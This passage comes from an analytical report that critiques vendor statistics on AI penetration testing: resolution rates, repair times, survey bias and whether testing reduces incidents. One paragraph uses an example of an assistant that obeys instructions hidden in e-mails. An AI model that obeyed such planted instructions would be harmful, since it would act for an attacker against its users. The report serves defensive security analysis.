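The Cyentia Institute also reports that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but this is a poor comparison for the 38%, which is calculated from all the high-risk AI findings together. A few large customers that leave hundreds of flaws open would lower a pooled figure like that a lot, but would barely change the figure for the typical organisation. The figure for APIs is a better comparison because it covers a single type of test.

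Cobalt slightly exaggerates the backlog of serious AI flaws. *The AI Pentesting Pulse* claims that two stay open for every one that a customer fixes, and Cobalt advertises its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) with the same ratio. But if 38.4% are resolved, 61.6% are open, or 1.6 for every one fixed.

In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, which a customer's security team often cannot fix. This is plausible, because a company cannot retrain a model it rents. If testers show that its assistant obeys instructions hidden in e-mails, the company can stop the assistant from sending mail without approval. That removes much of the danger, but a tester who repeats the attack may still see the model obey the instructions. Whether the finding counts as resolved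 then depends on whether the testing firm records the model's behaviour or the harm it could do.

The rate may also be lower because AI findings are probably newer on average than the rest of Cobalt's five-year collection, so customers have had less time to deal with them. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the median time to repair a high-risk AI flaw was only 36 days.

That median had risen from 19 days in 2025. Cobalt argues that the increase is a good sign, because customers fixed the easy flaws first and have now started on harder ones. The figures are consistent with this, since customers also fixed a larger share of flaws. But the median would also rise if customers had fixed old flaws they had ignored for months. To tell the difference, Cobalt would need to compare repair times for flaws of the same type and age.

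A post on the Cloud Security Alliance's site (2026) reports that 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. These alerts concern known flaws in AI software packages, the kind that ordinary dependency scanning finds, and have little to do with how a model behaves. One outdated package on a thousand machines could also produce a thousand alerts. The figure suggests that companies are slow to update AI software, but it isn't comparable to Cobalt's 38%, which measures something different.

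### Who answers and who pays

Pentera, HackerOne, Cobalt, CyberCX and BreachLock all sell security testing, so they benefit if readers conclude that companies need more of it. This doesn't make their numbers false. Outside organisations ran Pentera's survey and analysed Cobalt's tests, and Cobalt published the improvement in repair rates as well as the bad news. The sellers' interests show more in which findings they emphasise. HackerOne led with the 28-point gap rather than the finding that two-thirds of organisations test most of their AI.

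Sellers' research also tends to support their own methods. Cobalt, whose service relies on human testers, reports that 78% of security teams have had automated tools miss critical flaws, and recommends human-led tests for AI. The finding may well be true, since prompt scanners miss a lot. But human testers miss flaws too, and the figure would be more useful alongside the share of teams that have known human testers to miss them.

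The customers in testing firms' records are not typical either. A company that pays for an AI penetration test probably takes security more seriously than most, so its systems may have fewer flaws than average. But it may also have picked its riskiest application for testing, or called in testers because it already suspected a problem. CyberCX's 50% could therefore be higher or lower than the chance that an untested AI application has a severe flaw.

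Surveys of leaders may also overstate how much testing organisations do. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the work agreed. Pentera surveyed only senior executives, and HackerOne surveyed security leaders. If leaders are as optimistic about testing as they are about repairs, actual testing is considerably lower than the 52% and 66% in those surveys. Neither company published separate answers from practitioners that would allow a check.

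Most of the surveys also don't define "test". A formal test of the company assistant could be an afternoon with a prompt scanner or six weeks of attacks on a simulated mailbox, and both would count equally towards HackerOne's 61%. A more useful survey would cover which parts of the system the testers could reach, whether they planted hostile material in documents and e-mails, how many times they repeated each attack, and whether they tested again after the model last changed.

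### Which flaws go untested

None of these sources shows which classes of flaw organisations leave untested. Pentera's list of scenarios comes closest. Of its respondents, 68% test for prompt injection, 68% for AI accounts with excessive permissions and 45% for unapproved use of AI tools. The list omits tampered model files, poisoned documents, leaked training data and runaway costs, so the results don't measure how often companies test for those.

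Cobalt's breakdown shows what testers found, but not what they tested for. Model theft hardly appears in it, which could mean that the flaw is rare, that few customers own a model worth stealing, or that testers seldom spend days sending a model thousands of questions to see whether they can copy it. A record of what each test covered would distinguish between these explanations.

Indirect evidence suggests that organisations neglect some types of flaw. Three-quarters of Pentera's respondents rely on ordinary security tools to protect their AI, and in published tests standard code analysers found only about a quarter of the flaws in agent software. Companies that use nothing else are probably missing many flaws of the kinds those tests covered. But the respondents' tools include many besides code analysers, and about half of the companies also use penetration testers, so this evidence can't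 show how many companies miss a particular flaw.

### Whether testing reduces incidents

HackerOne is the only one of these sources to link the amount of AI testing to incidents. Organisations that test at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an incident than those that test less. HackerOne concludes that wider coverage reduces the likelihood of an incident, but it surveyed each organisation only once and compared the answers, which can't show that testing caused the difference.

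The number of AI systems an organisation has could explain the whole relationship between test coverage and incidents. In the same survey, organisations with eight to ten AI systems reported 82% more types of attack than those with two. A company with two systems can easily test both and reach 100% coverage, and it also has fewer systems to attack. It would report high coverage and few incidents even if its tests were useless.

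The difference is also smaller than it appears from the headline. Among organisations that test 60% or less of their AI, 89% reported an attack or vulnerability. The figure for all respondents was 84%, so it must have been about 81% among those that test more. With groups of roughly 100 and 200 organisations, a difference of eight points is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce.

HackerOne's definition of an incident includes both attacks and vulnerabilities. A company whose testers find a flaw in its assistant before anyone exploits it therefore has an incident to report, while a company with the same flaw that never tests might report nothing. This would hide some of the benefit of testing. Past attacks could hide more of it if they prompt companies to test. Grosse and colleagues found that the number of precautions an organisation had in place was related to whether it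 had already experienced an incident.

Incident rates differ widely between surveys. In Cobalt's survey, 19% of organisations confirmed a security incident involving AI in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. HackerOne's figure of 84% is more than four times as high. The main reason seems to be that it includes vulnerabilities. Employees' unapproved use of AI, such as pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot, caused 44% of the incidents in Cobalt's survey. Testing the company's own assistant, however thorough, would not have prevented those incidents.

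Following the same organisations over time would provide better evidence. DSIT's Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey already does this for general cyber security in medium and large businesses and high-income charities, and examines how their security measures relate to the likelihood and impact of incidents. A similar study of AI could record when each organisation began specialised testing and how many AI systems it had, and count successful attacks separately from flaws that testers found. It would still have to allow for other changes, because a company that starts testing its assistant may restrict the assistant's permissions in the same month.
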